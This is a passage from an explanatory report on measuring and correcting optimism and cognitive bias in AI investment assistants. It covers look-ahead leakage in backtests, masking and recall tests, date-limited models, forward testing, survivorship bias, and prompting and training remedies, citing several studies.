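The larger models, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro, came close to the true *ρ* when forecasting one step ahead. The smaller ones, including GPT-4o, overestimated how much of the latest value would carry over, as people do. At five steps ahead, the larger models overestimated it too. These models are now several generations old, but the result is a reason to test extrapolation at the horizon the assistant's users care about, not only at the shortest one.

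Slanted documents are the easiest cause to test, because a tester can switch retrieval off or change the documents, as Hu and Zhao did. Telling the model that a source is biased may not stop it from copying. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) gave GPT-4o and an open Qwen model summaries of three papers on loss aversion, the tendency to give a loss more weight than an equal gain. The papers' estimates were that a loss weighs 1.96, 1.31 and 1.07 times as much as a gain.

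The models then accepted or refused a series of bets, and the loss aversion in the paper predicted the loss aversion in their choices. They copied it even though the text described it as a bias. The instruction to use only the information provided probably encouraged this. In another experiment, where people preferred one of two currencies of equal value, the models adopted the preference but followed it less often when it cost them more.

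An assistant may therefore follow an analyst's report even when the report discloses that the analyst's bank underwrote the shares. A tester can check this by giving the assistant the report with and without the disclosure, as with the warnings in company filings.

### When the estimate is sound and the recommendation is not

Zheng's experiment with irrelevant images shows that a bullish recommendation need not come from a bullish forecast, although the explanations so far mostly assume that it does. The models chose between a bond that always paid $3 and a stock that either gained or lost $10. A good stock gained 75% of the time and a bad one 25%. The models were not told whether the stock was good, but they saw the payoff after each of six rounds and estimated the probability, *p*, that it was.

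A good stock earns $5 on average and a bad one loses $5, so a stock that is good with probability *p* has an expected payoff of 5*p* − 5(1 − *p*), or 10*p* − 5. This is more than the bond's $3 only if *p* is above 80%. If the two kinds are equally likely at the start, one gain raises *p* to 75%, and the bond is still the better choice. A second gain raises it to 90%, which makes the stock better.

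The images changed the models' choices but hardly changed their estimates, and the models would have earned significantly more if they had acted on those estimates. GPT-5 models were less affected than older ones. But when Zheng asked for the probability immediately after the image, the image changed the estimate as well.

CUHK Business School quotes one of its researchers on a similar problem outside investment, in which a model calculates the right answer and then overrides it with a rule of thumb. A tester can check an investment assistant for this by comparing its recommendation with the one its own figures support. If the figures are sound but the advice isn't, giving the model better information about companies may not fix the problem.

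Bini and colleagues found a related split when they tested twelve models. They asked ten questions about beliefs, which test whether a model judges probabilities correctly, and six about preferences, which test how it chooses between known risks. Larger and newer models did better on beliefs but were more likely to make the same mistakes as people on preferences. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten belief questions correctly, while the older Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two. Claude 3 Opus gave typical human answers to four of the six preference questions, and the older Claude 2 to one.

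The researchers suggest that more data and computing power improved the models' beliefs, while training on human feedback made their preferences more like people's. They did not test either idea, and their models were from the GPT-4 and Claude 3 generation.

Javad Keshavarz, Cayman Seagraves and Stace Sirmans tested 48 models with pairs of questions that differed only in a detail that should not matter. For example, one version of a question gave a bond a 90% chance of keeping its investment-grade rating, and the other a 10% chance of losing it. The models were more likely to recommend an investment described in positive terms. *Testing how AI makes investment-related decisions* (Schmitt, 2026) reports that newer models were less affected by such wording and by irrelevant past prices, but were much more averse to losses.

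Stronger loss aversion should make recommendations more cautious, so a newer model could be too optimistic about shares and still recommend too few of them. LeCompte's *AIs Only Human?* reports that the three researchers suspect the biases come from human-written training text, statistical learning and rewards for seeming helpful. Two of these are among the explanations considered here, and the experiment was not designed to separate them.

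The finding on loss aversion is also in dispute. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) tested seven models and found that all of them leaned the opposite way from people, giving losses less weight. That result was not statistically significant, because there were only five questions on loss aversion and results differed widely between them. Positive and negative wording also affected the models in the opposite way from people, and that result was significant. A claim that new models share human investors' biases therefore depends heavily on which models and questions the researchers chose.

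### The experiment that would settle it

Researchers could test inheritance directly by training the same model twice, with and without analyst research, and measuring the optimism of both versions before and after identical post-training. Suppose the version with analyst research overestimated returns by three percentage points before post-training and five after, while the version without it overestimated them by one point before and three after. Of the first version's final five points, analyst research would account for two, post-training for another two, and something else for one.

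The version without analyst research would also have to exclude news articles that repeat analysts' ratings. Researchers should replace all the excluded text with an equal amount of other writing about the same companies, such as their filings. Otherwise this version would be trained on less information about those companies, which might explain any difference in the results. A third version, trained on the same reports with equal numbers of buy and sell ratings, would show whether the slant itself matters. Each version needs several training runs, because two runs on identical text can produce somewhat different models.

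Before post-training, a model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. If the text ends with "our rating on the shares is", the model will imitate an analyst, regardless of what return it would forecast itself. Researchers should therefore ask every version of the model for numerical forecasts for dates after the knowledge cutoff, using the same worked examples in each prompt.

No one appears to have published this experiment, so no one has shown that assistants inherit their optimism from analyst research. In the closest substitute, Zheng gave a model extra training on invented news, but the training did not use analyst reports and the model had already been through post-training.

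*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) offers a way to separate the effects of pretraining and post-training. The researchers took two pretrained models and trained each separately on both models' instruction data, the example questions and answers used in post-training. They measured 32 cognitive biases in the four models this produced. If models with the same pretraining have similar biases, pretraining is the likelier source, and if models with the same instruction data do, post-training is. They traced the biases mainly to pretraining, with some influence from later training. The experiment could not show which part of the pretraining text was responsible.

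Parts of the full experiment could be run on a fairly small budget. Developers of open models often release versions from before and after post-training, so a tester could ask both for return forecasts. Researchers could also take two copies of an open model and continue pretraining one on analyst reports and the other on company filings. If the copy trained on analyst reports did not become more optimistic even after such concentrated training, inheritance would look much less likely.

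Testers who can't train a model can check whether its optimism peaks where analysts' optimism does. A tester could compare companies whose shares the analyst's bank underwrote with others of similar age, size, industry and past return whose analysts had no such tie:

*extra optimism = optimism against outcomes for underwritten companies − optimism against outcomes for similar companies*

The tester would calculate this for analysts and for the model, without giving the model any analyst reports. If analysts show extra optimism and the model does not, that would be evidence against the model having inherited their optimism.

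A positive result would be harder to interpret, because companies that have just sold shares also receive publicity and publish upbeat material of their own, and their bad news may not have come out yet. Showing that the model's errors rise and fall with the analysts' errors would not be enough, because an unexpected recession would make both sets of forecasts too high.

Earnings forecasts offer a more distinctive pattern. Analysts tend to forecast too high a year ahead and slightly too low just before the announcement. A model that had absorbed their habits might do the same, while one with a simple tendency to please would forecast too high at both dates. This test would separate inheritance from a tendency to please, but it isn't conclusive either, because a model could also learn from news coverage that companies usually beat the final consensus.

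Models may also influence analysts. Cao and colleagues found that after ChatGPT's release, US-based analysts became slightly more optimistic about Chinese companies than China-based analysts. The change was greatest for companies whose bad news had appeared mainly in Chinese media, and ChatGPT was also more optimistic about those companies. The researchers could not observe which analysts used ChatGPT, so this is only suggestive. Still, if a current model agrees with current analysts, a tester can't assume that the model learned from them. Underwriting ties from before ChatGPT's release in late 2022 are safer evidence, because no chatbot's forecasts could have affected them.

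## Backtesting without letting the model know the outcome

Using underwriting ties from before ChatGPT avoids one problem, but current models' training data includes what later happened to those companies. A backtest, which tries out a forecasting or trading method on past data, therefore risks look-ahead leakage, in which the model draws on information from after the date in the question.

Researchers mostly worry that leakage makes models look too accurate. It can also hide optimism, because a model that has learned which stocks fell is less likely to recommend them. Suppose that 60 of 100 stocks rise, and that a model with no memory of the period rates 90 of the 100 "buy". A model that has learned the outcomes rates only 75 "buy", made up of the 60 that rose and 15 others.

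| | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| Stocks rated "buy" | 90 | 75 |
| Buys that rose | 54 | 60 |
| Share of buys that were right | 60% | 80% |
| Excess of buys over risers | 30 | 15 |

The model with memory looks better calibrated because its buys are right more often and closer in number to the stocks that rose. But if it has the same optimism, it will issue 90 buys with 60% accuracy on dates after its knowledge cutoff. Investors ask about the future, so the backtest would miss the optimism in the answers they get.

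Numerical forecasts have the same problem. If a model's answer blends the forecast it would make without memory and the true outcome, with a weight *w* on the outcome, then:

*measured optimism = (1 − w) × optimism without memory*

With *w* at 0.6, forecasts that would otherwise be ten percentage points too high appear to be only four points too high.

### What models have learned about past markets

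In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) asked GPT-4o for past economic and market figures. For dates before its October 2023 knowledge cutoff, it gave the exact level of the S&P 500 on some days and unemployment rates correct to a tenth of a percentage point. It recalled individual share prices better for prominent companies and recent years.

Telling the model to ignore later information did not work. Lopez-Lira and colleagues told GPT-4o to use nothing from after 2010 and asked whether US economic growth in a given quarter would exceed 2.5%. It was right 97.6% of the time for quarters before 2010 and 98.0% of the time for quarters after. Its accuracy was 40% for quarters beyond its real cutoff, though that figure can cover only a handful of quarters. The near-perfect score after 2010 is enough to show that the model still used information it had been told to ignore.

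Lower accuracy wouldn't have proved that the instruction worked, either. A model that has learned the outcomes may still answer like a poor forecaster because it was prompted to. Lopez-Lira and colleagues therefore warn that biases measured within the training period may be a kind of role-play. This applies to optimism too, so a bullish backtest is no more trustworthy than a balanced one.

Leakage also affects tasks that don't look like forecasting. An article about housing from 2007 might have seemed optimistic at the time, but a model trained on accounts of the 2008 crash may classify it as negative. A current model could make the same mistake when scoring the tone of old analyst reports. *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models* (Sarkar and Vafa, 2024) found that when Llama models listed companies' risks from earnings calls held before the pandemic, they included COVID-19.

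A model's memory of past markets can be wrong, as well as giving it an unfair advantage in a backtest. *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (2026) found that confident false recall harmed forecasts more than having no recall. A model could therefore be too optimistic about a past date because it misremembers a rally.

Retrieved documents can also leak the outcome. In *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration*, Kong, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out that publishers edit pages without changing the date, and that search engines rank old pages by their later importance. In one study they cite, searches limited to documents from before 2020 still returned material shaped by the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. They recommend using archived copies that show each page as it was on the date being tested.

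### Hiding names and dates

If a model can't tell which company a text describes, it should be unable to recall what happened next. Glasserman and Lin (2023), in *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*, tried hiding companies' identities from GPT-3.5, whose training text ended in September 2021. They replaced the company's name and its best-known products in each headline with "Blahblahblah" and asked the model whether the news was good or bad for the share price. They then simulated buying shares after good news and selling short after bad news, holding each position for about a day.

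They used 129,431 headlines gathered from the web and 181,908 from Thomson Reuters, the latter all about S&P 500 companies. The table gives average daily returns in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point).

| Headlines and period | Names shown | Names hidden | p-value of difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web, inside training period | 25.08 | 30.97 | 0.066 |
| Thomson Reuters, inside training period | 10.74 | 13.84 | 0.017 |
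| Web, after training period | 16.32 | 11.09 | 0.23 |
| Thomson Reuters, after training period | 6.07 | 12.23 | 0.064 |

Inside the training period, the model did better without company names, even though leakage should have helped it when it saw them. Glasserman and Lin conclude that general knowledge about a company interfered with how the model read the headline, and that this "distraction effect" outweighed any leakage. Leakage may still have occurred, because the comparison measures only the net effect of leakage and distraction.

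Memory of later events can mislead a model in a backtest. When Pfizer agreed to buy Allergan for $160 billion, GPT-3.5 classified the headline as bad news for Allergan if the company's name was shown and good news if it was hidden. Allergan's shares rose 6% at first, but the deal collapsed six months later and they fell 15%. When the name was shown, GPT-3.5 may have drawn on training data about the collapse to classify a headline written before it happened.

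The headlines with names also led to costlier mistakes. In the web sample, trades lost an average of 2.42% when GPT-3.5 was wrong with the name and neutral without it, compared with 0.97% when it was wrong without the name and neutral with it.

Hiding a company's identity is harder in a longer text. Lopez-Lira and colleagues removed names, numbers, places and dates from earnings calls, and GPT-4o still identified the company in every call by Apple, Meta and Microsoft. It also named the right quarter and year for 93.2% of Apple's calls. The furniture maker Ethan Allen is much less famous, but GPT-4o recognised one of its calls from remarks about delayed shipments and a large overseas order.

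More thorough masking also removes the evidence. *Anonymization and Information Loss* (2025) instructs a model to remove products, industries, dates and every number, so a reader can't tell whether profits rose by 2% or 50%.

Masking company names can also hide the optimism being tested, because a company's fame may be the cause of it. An assistant that is too bullish about Nvidia because so much has been written about the company could look balanced when it doesn't know the company is Nvidia. Comparing answers with and without names is more useful for periods after the model's knowledge cutoff, when the difference can't come from remembered outcomes and must reflect the model's other associations with the company.

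### Testing whether memory affects the forecasts

Instead of removing memory, a tester can measure it. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, gave Llama-3.3-70B a company's name and a date, with no news, and asked whether the share price went up or down that day. The model could also answer "unknown". They measured recall as the probability it placed on the two definite answers:

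*recall = P(up) + P(down)*

On 29 July 2020, shares in the photography company Kodak rose by as much as 318% after news of a government loan to make drug ingredients. The model gave "up" a probability of about 99.99% when it was given only the company's name and the date. Recall was at least 0.95 for roughly 23% of cases from the training period, and below 0.0001 for all 7,806 cases from 2024, after the model's cutoff.

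Gao and colleagues then tested whether this memory affected the model's reading of 91,357 Bloomberg headlines from 2012 to 2023. They scored each reading as 1 for good news, 0 for neutral and −1 for bad, and estimated:

*next-day return = a × signal + b × recall + c × (signal × recall)*

The equation also adjusts for differences between companies and between dates. If *c* is positive, the headline signal predicts returns better where the model remembers more, which suggests leakage. The estimates were 0.141 for *a* and 0.162 for *c*, so moving the signal up one step predicted a return 0.141 percentage points higher with no recall and 0.303 points higher with full recall. A similar test on companies' investment spending found a smaller effect in the same direction.

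Recall here means that the model committed to an answer, whether or not it was correct. Many of the answers must have been wrong, because a one-standard-deviation increase in the model's leaning towards "up" predicted an increase in returns of only about 3% of a standard deviation. The increase would have been far larger if the model had remembered every outcome correctly.

News coverage may also confound the test. Heavily reported events are easier for the model to recall and may move prices more, so a headline could predict returns better on those days even without leakage. Gao and colleagues found no significant interaction in 2024 and take this as confirmation that leakage caused the earlier interaction. But recall hardly varied in 2024, so the test could not have detected an interaction even if heavy coverage had caused the earlier one. Controlling for the number of articles about each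 event would be a better check.

The headline signal still predicted returns in 2024, so leakage was not the only reason it worked. The test can detect leakage but cannot measure how much of the result it explains.

The same recall question can help uncover hidden optimism. A tester could measure optimism against outcomes separately for cases where the model commits to an answer and cases where it answers "unknown". If optimism is greater in the "unknown" cases, memory may have been hiding it in the other cases. The two groups should contain companies of similar size, because models remember more about large ones.

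### Models trained only on text up to a date

The cleanest solution is to use a model trained only on text from before the period being tested. He, Lv and colleagues (2025) trained an early series of such models in *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*. Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve in *DATEDGPT*, one for each year from 2013 to 2024. Each of the twelve has 1.3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and was trained on about 100 billion tokens that a web archive had collected by the model's cutoff date.

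Post-training can reintroduce later knowledge, since developers have usually written the examples recently or generated them with a current model. Yan and colleagues made question-and-answer pairs from each year's own documents and allowed only words from the source document and a list of connecting words. A current model still chose which documents and facts to use, so a little hindsight could remain in the selection.

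One test measured leakage by having models classify 61,290 headlines from 2014 to 2024. In the clean version, each year's headlines went to the model whose training data ended a year earlier. In the leaky version, the model whose training data ended in 2024 classified all of them.

| Measure | Without leakage | With leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Return per standard deviation of signal | 28.3 basis points | 33.0 basis points |
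| Annualised Sharpe ratio | 3.20 | 3.65 |

The figure of 28.3 basis points means that when the headline signal was one standard deviation more favourable, the next day's return was 0.283 percentage points higher on average. The Sharpe ratio compares a strategy's reward with its risk:

*Sharpe ratio = (average return − return on cash) / standard deviation of returns*

A strategy that beats cash by 10% a year with a standard deviation of 20% has a Sharpe ratio of 0.5. With leakage, the return measure was about 17% higher and the Sharpe ratio was 14% higher. Some of this difference may reflect the quality of the models, because the 2024 model also did slightly better than the 2013 model on general tests.

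Yan and colleagues also report a leakage premium of 26.4 basis points. They split the leaky model's signal into the clean model's signal and the difference between the two. The premium is the extra return associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in that difference, so it is not the same as the gap between 28.3 and 33.0. The premium shows that the later text added information about returns, but not that leakage nearly doubled the strategy's profits.

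Larger date-limited models may be almost as useful as ordinary ones. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (Kelly, Malamud and colleagues, 2026) found that portfolios based on such models performed close to those based on models trained on the full period. The paper's largest model has 4 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens, and the paper reports that the extra scale substantially narrowed the gap in quality. These models are still far smaller than those in commercial assistants.

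A date-limited model can therefore show how much leakage changes a result, but not how optimistic a particular assistant is, especially if that optimism comes from the assistant's own post-training. The *DATEDGPT* figures concern predictive power, but the same answers could also reveal hidden optimism if one compared how often the clean and leaky models called the same headlines good news.

### Removing memory as the model answers

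Training a large model again for every test date would cost too much, so some researchers try to correct its answers instead. Li, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, call their method FinCAD. They run the model with the financial data for a decision and again with only the company's name, the date and a prompt designed to bring out its memory. They then subtract part of the memory-based score for each possible next token:

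*corrected score = (1 + α) × score with data − α × score from memory*

For example, suppose the model scores "buy" at 2 and "sell" at 1 with the data, but "buy" at 3 and "sell" at 0 from memory. With α at 0.5, both corrected scores are 1.5, so the chance of "buy" falls from 73% to 50%. FinCAD sets α separately for each stock and date. It corrects most strongly when the model is unusually confident about that date, and is designed to preserve a general belief that the company is strong.

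Li, Wang and Ma tested the method on Nvidia, Microsoft, Apple, Netflix and Amazon. It cut the final value of Qwen2.5-14B's 2010–2020 portfolios by an average of 45.4%. In the Nvidia test, $100,000 grew to $237,000 with the method and $1,089,000 without it. In 2025, after the model's cutoff, the method changed little.

The lower returns don't prove that FinCAD removed only leakage, because any change that made the model hold less stock during a decade of rising prices would also have reduced its returns. Even before the correction, Qwen2.5-14B earned less on each of the five shares than it would have by holding them, so its memory can't have been a reliable guide to trading.

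Better evidence comes from ranking eleven models by their Sharpe ratios on the S&P 500. The ranking for 2010–2020 had an average correlation of 0.779 with the ranking for 2025, where 1 would mean the same order. FinCAD raised this to 0.846, while hiding names reduced it to 0.547 and a stricter instruction not to use later knowledge reduced it to 0.482. However, FinCAD's improvement disappears if Qwen2.5-14B is left out. All the models had between 7 and 14 billion parameters.

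FinCAD can also overcorrect when used to test for optimism. If the model has memorised that a share rose, subtracting the effect of that memory pushes its answer towards "sell", perhaps further than if it had never had the memory. The corrected proportion of "buy" answers is therefore a poor estimate of how far the assistant naturally leans towards "buy".

The method that Merchant and Levy (2025) describe in *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias in LLMs* uses two small models, one trained further on text to forget and the other on text to keep. The difference between their scores adjusts the large model's score for each token:

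*corrected score = large model's score + α × (score from "keep" model − score from "forget" model)*

The method greatly reduced a 27-billion-parameter model's recall of company mergers, with little loss of general ability. In a stock-picking test on airlines, it made the model rely less on old reports about Southwest and United. That test removed older information in favour of recent news, whereas a backtest has to remove information from after the date being tested. Merchant and Levy did not test whether the method makes backtested returns more realistic. The method can also fail when the small models expect a different answer format from the large one.

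### Recording forecasts before the outcome exists

A forward test avoids leakage because nobody has yet written about the outcome. Zhang's live calls and the portfolios that Carlin and colleagues recorded in advance were both forward tests. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) does the same for US economic statistics, collecting models' estimates before the official release.

Testing a model on past dates after its knowledge cutoff is quicker than a forward test, which asks about outcomes that haven't happened yet, but it is less secure. As Kong and colleagues note, models sometimes give details of events after their stated cutoffs, and a live search can return the outcome. A forward test avoids both problems if the tester stores each answer with its date, the model version and any documents the assistant retrieved.

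The cost is time, and a forward test of share returns may need a great deal of it. With returns as variable as in the GPT-4o test (a standard deviation of 11.17 points a month), a tester would need about 640 independent cases for that test's gap of 0.88 points to equal two standard errors:

*n = (2 × 11.17 / 0.88)² ≈ 640*

Following 54 stocks for a year would produce that many forecasts, but they wouldn't be independent, because stocks move together. If the market's monthly return has a standard deviation of 4.5 points, the standard error after twelve months is 1.3 points, no matter how many stocks the test includes. Reducing it to 0.44 points, half of 0.88, would take about 105 months, or nearly nine years.

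Other tests give results sooner. A tester can measure whether the assistant is more optimistic than analysts without waiting for outcomes, by comparing its forecasts with the consensus on the same day. Earnings forecasts can be checked every quarter, and earnings don't swing with investor sentiment. Asking which stocks will beat an index removes most of the effect of market movements but, like asking for a ranking of stocks, can't measure optimism about shares in general.

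### Failed companies, short samples and trading costs

A backtest without leakage can still be too favourable. Kong and colleagues reviewed 164 papers on language models in finance from 2023 to 2025 and counted how many discussed each of five sources of bias. No bias came up in more than 28.0% of papers, the share that discussed trading and running costs. Look-ahead leakage came up in 26.8% and survivorship in 1.2%. A paper can avoid a bias without discussing it, so these figures don't show how many papers were biased.

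Leaving out companies that failed or left the stock market creates survivorship bias, which hides optimism much as leakage does. If 95 companies return 10% on average and five others lose everything, the average for all 100 is 4.5%. A model that forecasts 10% for every company matches the survivors' average but is 5.5 points too high overall. Using today's S&P 500 members for a test that starts in 2010 causes this problem, and so does writing questions about whichever companies get the most news.

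Li, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, cite estimates that survivorship bias distorts returns by 0.1 to 0.9 percentage points a year. Testing on a few famous winners can distort them more. One earlier study they list tested a trading system on three stocks for three months, and another used five stocks for six months.

Li, Kim and colleagues reran two AI trading systems, FinMem and FinAgent. The original FinMem study had reported a 61.8% gain on Tesla over six months. With GPT-4o, the rerun gained 5.3%, still much better than holding the shares, which fell 20.5%. They then extended the tests to two decades and included stocks that later left the market. On randomly chosen stocks, the Sharpe ratio was −0.25 for FinMem and 0.09 for FinAgent, compared with 0.32 for buying and holding.

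The systems performed poorly even though their models could have learned the outcomes in training. They were too cautious in rising markets and took too much risk in falling ones. A tester who averaged the results across both kinds of market could find no overall optimism and miss that the advice was too bullish when losses were most likely.

The paper recommends at least three years of data for daily trading and ten to twenty years or more for weekly or monthly strategies. Hardly any current model has a knowledge cutoff that far back, so a tester usually has to choose between a long period with leakage and a short period without it.

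Trading costs matter most for strategies that trade daily. In Glasserman and Lin's test, the strategy based on web headlines earned 25.08 basis points a day before costs when the model saw company names. If opening and closing a position cost 10 basis points for purchases and the same for short sales, costs would take 20 of those points. The Thomson Reuters strategy, which earned 10.74 points, would lose money. Costs don't change whether a forecast is too high, but an assistant that recommends a trade with an expected gain smaller than the trading costs is too optimistic about what the investor will keep.

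### Which method to use

With a closed model, the best quick test uses dates well after the stated cutoff, because the true cutoff is uncertain. The tester should turn off live search or replace it with saved documents. Some companies, including OpenAI, let users see the probabilities of the most likely tokens, which is enough for the recall question. Otherwise, the tester can ask that question many times and count the answers. The tester can also change the figures in an old company report. If the forecast stays the same when good results become bad ones, the model is probably relying on memory.

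With an open model, a tester can run the full recall test and then compare optimism before and after the cutoff, using similar companies and market conditions. FinCAD can serve as a sensitivity check: if turning on its correction changes a conclusion, that conclusion is too fragile to rely on. The corrected figure should not replace the original, though. A date-limited model can give a second estimate of how much leakage affects results on the same task.

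Anyone who can wait for results should start a forward test at once, even if they are also running a backtest. They should choose the companies by a fixed rule and keep those that later fail in the sample. They can compare the assistant's forecasts with analysts' forecasts on the first day and with reported earnings within months. Judging whether its forecasts for the share market as a whole are too optimistic will take years, and the developer will probably have replaced the model by then.

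## Training and prompting a model to give balanced advice

A developer has to decide what to aim for before trying to correct an assistant that is too optimistic. Equal numbers of "buy" and "sell" ratings are the wrong target, even though they would be easy to check.

### What balanced advice means

Advice is balanced if its forecasts match outcomes on average and it states the case against a stock as well as the case for it. The first condition means that optimism against outcomes is zero, which a model can achieve by making errors in opposite directions. If its forecasts are ten percentage points too high for small companies and ten too low for large ones, the overall average may look perfect. A stricter condition applies at every level of forecast:

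*average return of the stocks forecast to return f = f*

If a model is balanced, stocks it expects to return 8% should return about 8% on average, and about 60% of the stocks it gives a 60% chance of rising should rise. A model could meet this standard by forecasting the market's average return for every stock, so a balanced model may have no skill at choosing between stocks.

The right mix of ratings depends on what "buy" means. Suppose it means that a share will return more than cash over the next year, and 65 shares out of 100 do. An assistant that rates 50 of the 100 "buy" and 50 "sell" must be wrong about at least 15 of the sells. If "buy" instead means that a share will be among the 30 best performers, at least 20 of the 50 buys must be wrong.

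The case against a stock has to describe what could go wrong with that particular company, such as "a loan worth half the company's cash is due in March", because a warning like "shares can fall as well as rise" applies to every company. The risk should also affect the forecast, since a model can include a warning without adjusting its forecast. The arguments for and against need not be equally long, because some companies have few strengths.

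### Asking for less bias

Rewording the prompt is the easiest remedy. Chen and colleagues showed GPT-4o twelve months of returns, asked it to predict the market's direction, and tested four additions to the prompt. In the first three, they told it to think step by step, to apply a suitable model, or to consider human biases and avoid them. In the fourth, they summarised a finding by Greenwood and Shleifer (2014) that investors expect recent trends to continue and that such expectations predict returns badly. They also told GPT-4o to consider whether the latest pattern was likely to reverse.

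The table shows how much GPT-4o's score, which runs from −1 (down) to 1 (up), rose with past returns. The last column is the sum of the effects that Chen and colleagues estimated for each of the twelve months.

| Addition to the prompt | Latest month 5 points higher | All twelve months 1 point higher |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Think step by step | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| Apply a suitable model | 0.38 | 0.38 |
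| Avoid human biases | 0.48 | 0.33 |
| Finding about extrapolation | 0.31 | 0.31 |

Prompting GPT-4o with the specific finding worked best, reducing its response to the latest month by about 32% and to the whole year by 24%. The general warning about bias made it react slightly more to the latest month but less to the whole year. Even with the best prompt, its response to the latest month was more than four times that of the private investors in the comparison.

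A model that extrapolates less is more bullish after a fall, so reducing extrapolation does not always reduce optimism. Chen and colleagues also tried four additions to the prompt about single stocks, for which forecasts had exceeded the historical average by 0.61 percentage points a month. With the additions, the excess ranged from 0.56 to 0.87 points, so none helped much and at least one made the forecasts worse.

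In one of those additions, the researchers told GPT-4o to imagine the full range of outcomes first and warned that stating an average directly could bias the estimate upwards. They also asked for the probability of each of nine ranges of return, a method that makes people less optimistic. GPT-4o still gave gains too much probability. It could correctly list and define extrapolation and overconfidence when asked about investors' biases, so its optimism was not due to ignorance of them.

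### Presenting both sides

Warnings also did little in CFA Institute's *Managing LLM Bias in Investing* (2026), which tested whether favourable or unfavourable wording changes a model's view of the same financial facts. For example, a fund that has lost 20% from its peak can also be described as having kept 80% of its peak value. The researchers sent 900 prompts to each of nine OpenAI models, covering ten scenarios such as credit defaults, stress tests and client retention. Wording had the strongest and most consistent effects on judgements about client retention and falls from a peak.

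Defining this bias in the prompt barely reduced it. Having a person rewrite the prompt to present both the positive and the negative view worked best. The second-best method used a separate model to detect slanted prompts and restructure them. It worked in most cases and would be much cheaper to run on every user question.

The test partly guarantees the first method's success. Once both versions of a prompt contain both views, the prompts are almost the same, so the answers are bound to move closer together. The method is still useful because it makes the advice depend less on how a user phrases the question. But if a model's forecasts are five percentage points too high when the wording is neutral, presenting both sides may not reduce that error at all. In an earlier experiment, models that read equal numbers of invented arguments for buying and selling the same stock still favoured one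 answer.

### A fixed formula and a human reviewer

Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk (2026), in *Large Language Models and Stock Investing*, tested more detailed prompts in live markets. Both work for Spain's securities regulator. At the start of each month from April 2025 to January 2026, they asked ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity to score all 35 companies in the Ibex 35, Spain's main share index, on how likely they were to beat the market that month. They compared three approaches:

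- **Simple:** the model chose its own method.
- **Structured:** the prompt set a formula with twelve measures, from the ratio of price to earnings to recent news sentiment.
- **Supervised:** a person checked the structured answers and had the model correct its mistakes.

For each approach, they calculated the return from buying the five highest-scoring shares and selling short the five lowest.

| Result, averaged over four models | Simple | Structured | Supervised |
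|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly return above the index | 0.35% | 2.24% | 3.04% |
| Correct predictions of which shares would beat the index | 55.4% | 57.9% | 57.1% |

The formula limits how far a model can copy analysts. Sentiment makes up 15% of the score, and analysts' recommendations make up 20% of sentiment, so the recommendations account for only 3% of the total. News sentiment, which can carry analysts' views indirectly, accounts for another 12%.

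The reviewers found errors that a user could easily miss. Some models treated a low price relative to earnings as a bad sign, although the formula counted it as a sign that the share was cheap. One gave every bank the same score of 0.85. Others flagged their own mistake but kept using the wrong figure. Such errors can push a score either way, so correcting them should make the advice more accurate but not necessarily less bullish.

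Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk acknowledge that ten months is a short test. The share of correct predictions hardly differed between the three approaches. Each model scored 350 stock-months per approach, which gives a standard error of about 2.7 percentage points, and asking four models about the same shares reduces it only a little. The structured prompt also differed from the others in more than structure, since it set a cutoff date for information, promised a $1,000 tip for a better answer and threatened a penalty for a bad one. Reviewers were meant to use only information from before the month began, but they sometimes finished after that and could have been influenced by what had happened since.

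When the researchers averaged each score with one based on recent company filings, the simple approach's monthly return rose to about 1.0%, but the structured approach's fell to 1.7% and the supervised approach's to 2.0%. They attribute the falls to DeepSeek, which often failed to read long attachments in full. Replacing an analyst's report with a filing therefore helps only if the model can process the filing.

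These returns don't show whether the models were too optimistic, because the portfolio always held five long and five short positions. The researchers could test this with the same predictions by comparing the share of companies each model predicted would beat the index with the share that did.

### What the training labels teach

Prompts leave the model itself unchanged. Further training can alter its usual answers, but the result depends on the labels, the answers it learns to give. A model learns how common each label is as well as which evidence goes with it. Training usually minimises a measure called cross-entropy. For a report that contains no useful evidence, the average is:

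*loss = −Σ fₖ × log pₖ*

Here *fₖ* is the share of training examples with label *k*, and *pₖ* is the probability the model gives that label. The loss is lowest when the two are equal, so the model defaults to the label frequencies in its training data. The two possible sets of labels for the reports in *Fin-Bias* would give the model very different default probabilities.

| Label | Analysts' ratings | Labels based on later returns |
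|---|---|---|
| Bullish | 72.3% | 30% |
| Neutral | 27.4% | 40% |
| Bearish | 0.3% | 30% |

The starting odds still matter when a report contains clear evidence. Suppose a warning is four times as common in reports labelled bearish as in those labelled bullish. When the labels are analysts' ratings, the odds of bullish against bearish start at 6,410 to 26, or about 247 to 1, and the warning reduces them only to about 62 to 1. When the labels are based on returns, the odds start at 1 to 1, and the same warning makes bearish four times as likely as bullish.

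A developer could instead train on equal numbers of each analyst rating, but only 26 reports are bearish, so this would leave 78 of the 8,868 reports. It would also not correct ratings that were wrong.

Return-based labels have limits too. Hu and Zhao's labels rank shares against each other, so 30% are bullish even in a year when prices collapse. A model trained on these labels could learn which shares do better than others, but not whether shares in general are a good investment. When a report contains little information about future returns, "neutral" is always the most likely label. A model that gives only its most likely answer could therefore label almost everything "neutral", so the developer should also ask for its probabilities.

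### Training a model to prefer independent answers

Hu and Zhao used return-based labels in an experiment with direct preference optimization, a training method that compares two answers to the same prompt:

*loss = −log σ(β × [log(p(better) / p₀(better)) − log(p(worse) / p₀(worse))])*

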